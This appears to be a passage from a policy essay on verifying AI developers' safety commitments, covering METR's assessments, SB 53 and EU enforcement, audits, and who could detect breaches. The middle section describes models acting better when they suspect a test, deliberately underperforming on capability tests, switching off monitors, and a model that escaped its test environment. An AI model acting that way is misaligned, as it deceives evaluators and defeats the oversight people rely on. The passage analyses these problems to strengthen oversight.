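METR reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that it does not simply approve what it reviews. But METR agreed with the company's main conclusion, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR found a model too dangerous to use. Gyges is right that METR could then publish its finding but could not stop the company.

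### What the law adds

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to review their frameworks periodically and keep a changelog.

A regulator can check most of these duties by reading the published documents and checking their dates. Checking whether a company did what its framework requires is much harder, because a prosecutor first has to learn that something went wrong. Even the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which arose from published documents, has led to no known public ruling.

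Companies might write vaguer promises if those promises are enforceable, because a breach of a precise promise is easier to prove. The possible size of the fine adds to that pressure. Suppose a company promises to run a classifier on every request, and the classifier is off for 90 days. SB 53 is unclear about what counts as one violation, so a prosecutor might claim a single violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, or 90 violations, with fines of up to $90 million in total.

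The record only partly supports this theory. xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general criterion in June 2026, after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause by October 2024, and OpenAI loosened its deployment rule in 2025, when neither company faced fines under SB 53. Anthropic said it dropped the promise to pause because of competition, and in July 2026 it added detail to its threshold for automated research. A fairer test would compare revisions from before and after the law took effect, including some by developers the law does not cover. Zhu's data on revisions would be a good starting point.

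There is better evidence that companies divide their promises between documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it will use separate documents wherever legal requirements exceed or differ from what the policy covers. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to those documents. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures, which is a reasonable aim.

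This arrangement could reduce the pressure on companies to be vague, because they can make precise promises in their voluntary policies without much legal risk, though some risk may remain. Anthropic acknowledges that its policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", so it is unsettled how much of the policy California could enforce.

Outside audits still depend largely on the companies' goodwill. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company negotiates what its evaluators may see and publish. Even a parliamentary committee that asked to see the evidence behind METR's assessment did not get to see it.

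### When a model suspects a test

Even an evaluator with access to every log and the right to publish could be misled, because a model that detects signs that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. Apollo Research lists models' awareness of testing among the main limits on outside testing, and its earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

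Suppose an evaluator gives a model 3,000 opportunities to switch off a monitor, and it takes none of them. If the model treated every opportunity as real, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would take fewer than about 1 in 1,000. If it recognised nine in ten as tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only 300 trials provide evidence about its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, and the limit rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognised all 3,000, the trials provide no such evidence.

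The evaluator usually can't tell which of these situations applies. Some models write in their reasoning that a trial may be a test, so the evaluator can set those trials aside, but a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. The 300 trials that the model failed to recognise as tests may also be the least realistic or the least tempting ones.

Models can behave better when they suspect a test. Records of real work avoid part of this problem, which is one advantage of placing evaluators inside a company. A model fixing a colleague's code has less reason to suspect a test, and if it behaves well because it suspects one anyway, the company still gets the behaviour it wanted. But serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in a few months of records. Evaluators also depend on the company having kept records, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped its test environment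 in July.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for promises about what the model will choose to do, such as not sabotaging its developer. It can also undermine capability thresholds, if the model deliberately does badly on a test where a high score would lead to stricter safeguards. It has no effect on whether a company kept its logs for 30 days, and probably little on whether a separate classifier blocks a red team's requests.

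### Who could find a breach

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people have begun to discuss "verifying" and "auditing" too early. Cotra says companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. This objection applies much more to some promises than to others.

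| Promise | Who could find a breach today | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural: publish a report every six months | Anyone | The date of the last report |
| Method: run classifier C on every request | Staff and embedded evaluators | Counts of requests and of classifier results |
| Non-regression: keep safeguards at least as strong as the first classifier | Evaluators who can attack both versions | A working copy of the first classifier and an agreed set of attacks |
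| Property: no model reaches a computer it isn't authorised to use | The victim, staff and embedded evaluators | Complete network logs |
| Property: no novice becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Nobody directly, though a reviewer could show that the argument for it is weak | A definition of "significantly" and a trial with a control group |

More access would greatly help an evaluator check the promise about unauthorised computers, because a break-in usually leaves a trace. But checking the promise about novices requires a control group, which more access would not provide.

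Employees could notice more of these breaches than anyone else. Anthropic lets them report suspected non-compliance anonymously, and its board gets quarterly updates on the reports. If a report proves correct and involves a material risk to safety, the company promises to tell the board promptly but says only that it "may" tell the public.

The non-regression clause also depends on the developer keeping its first classifier and being able to run it. Otherwise, nobody will be able to test directly whether the current one is at least as strong.
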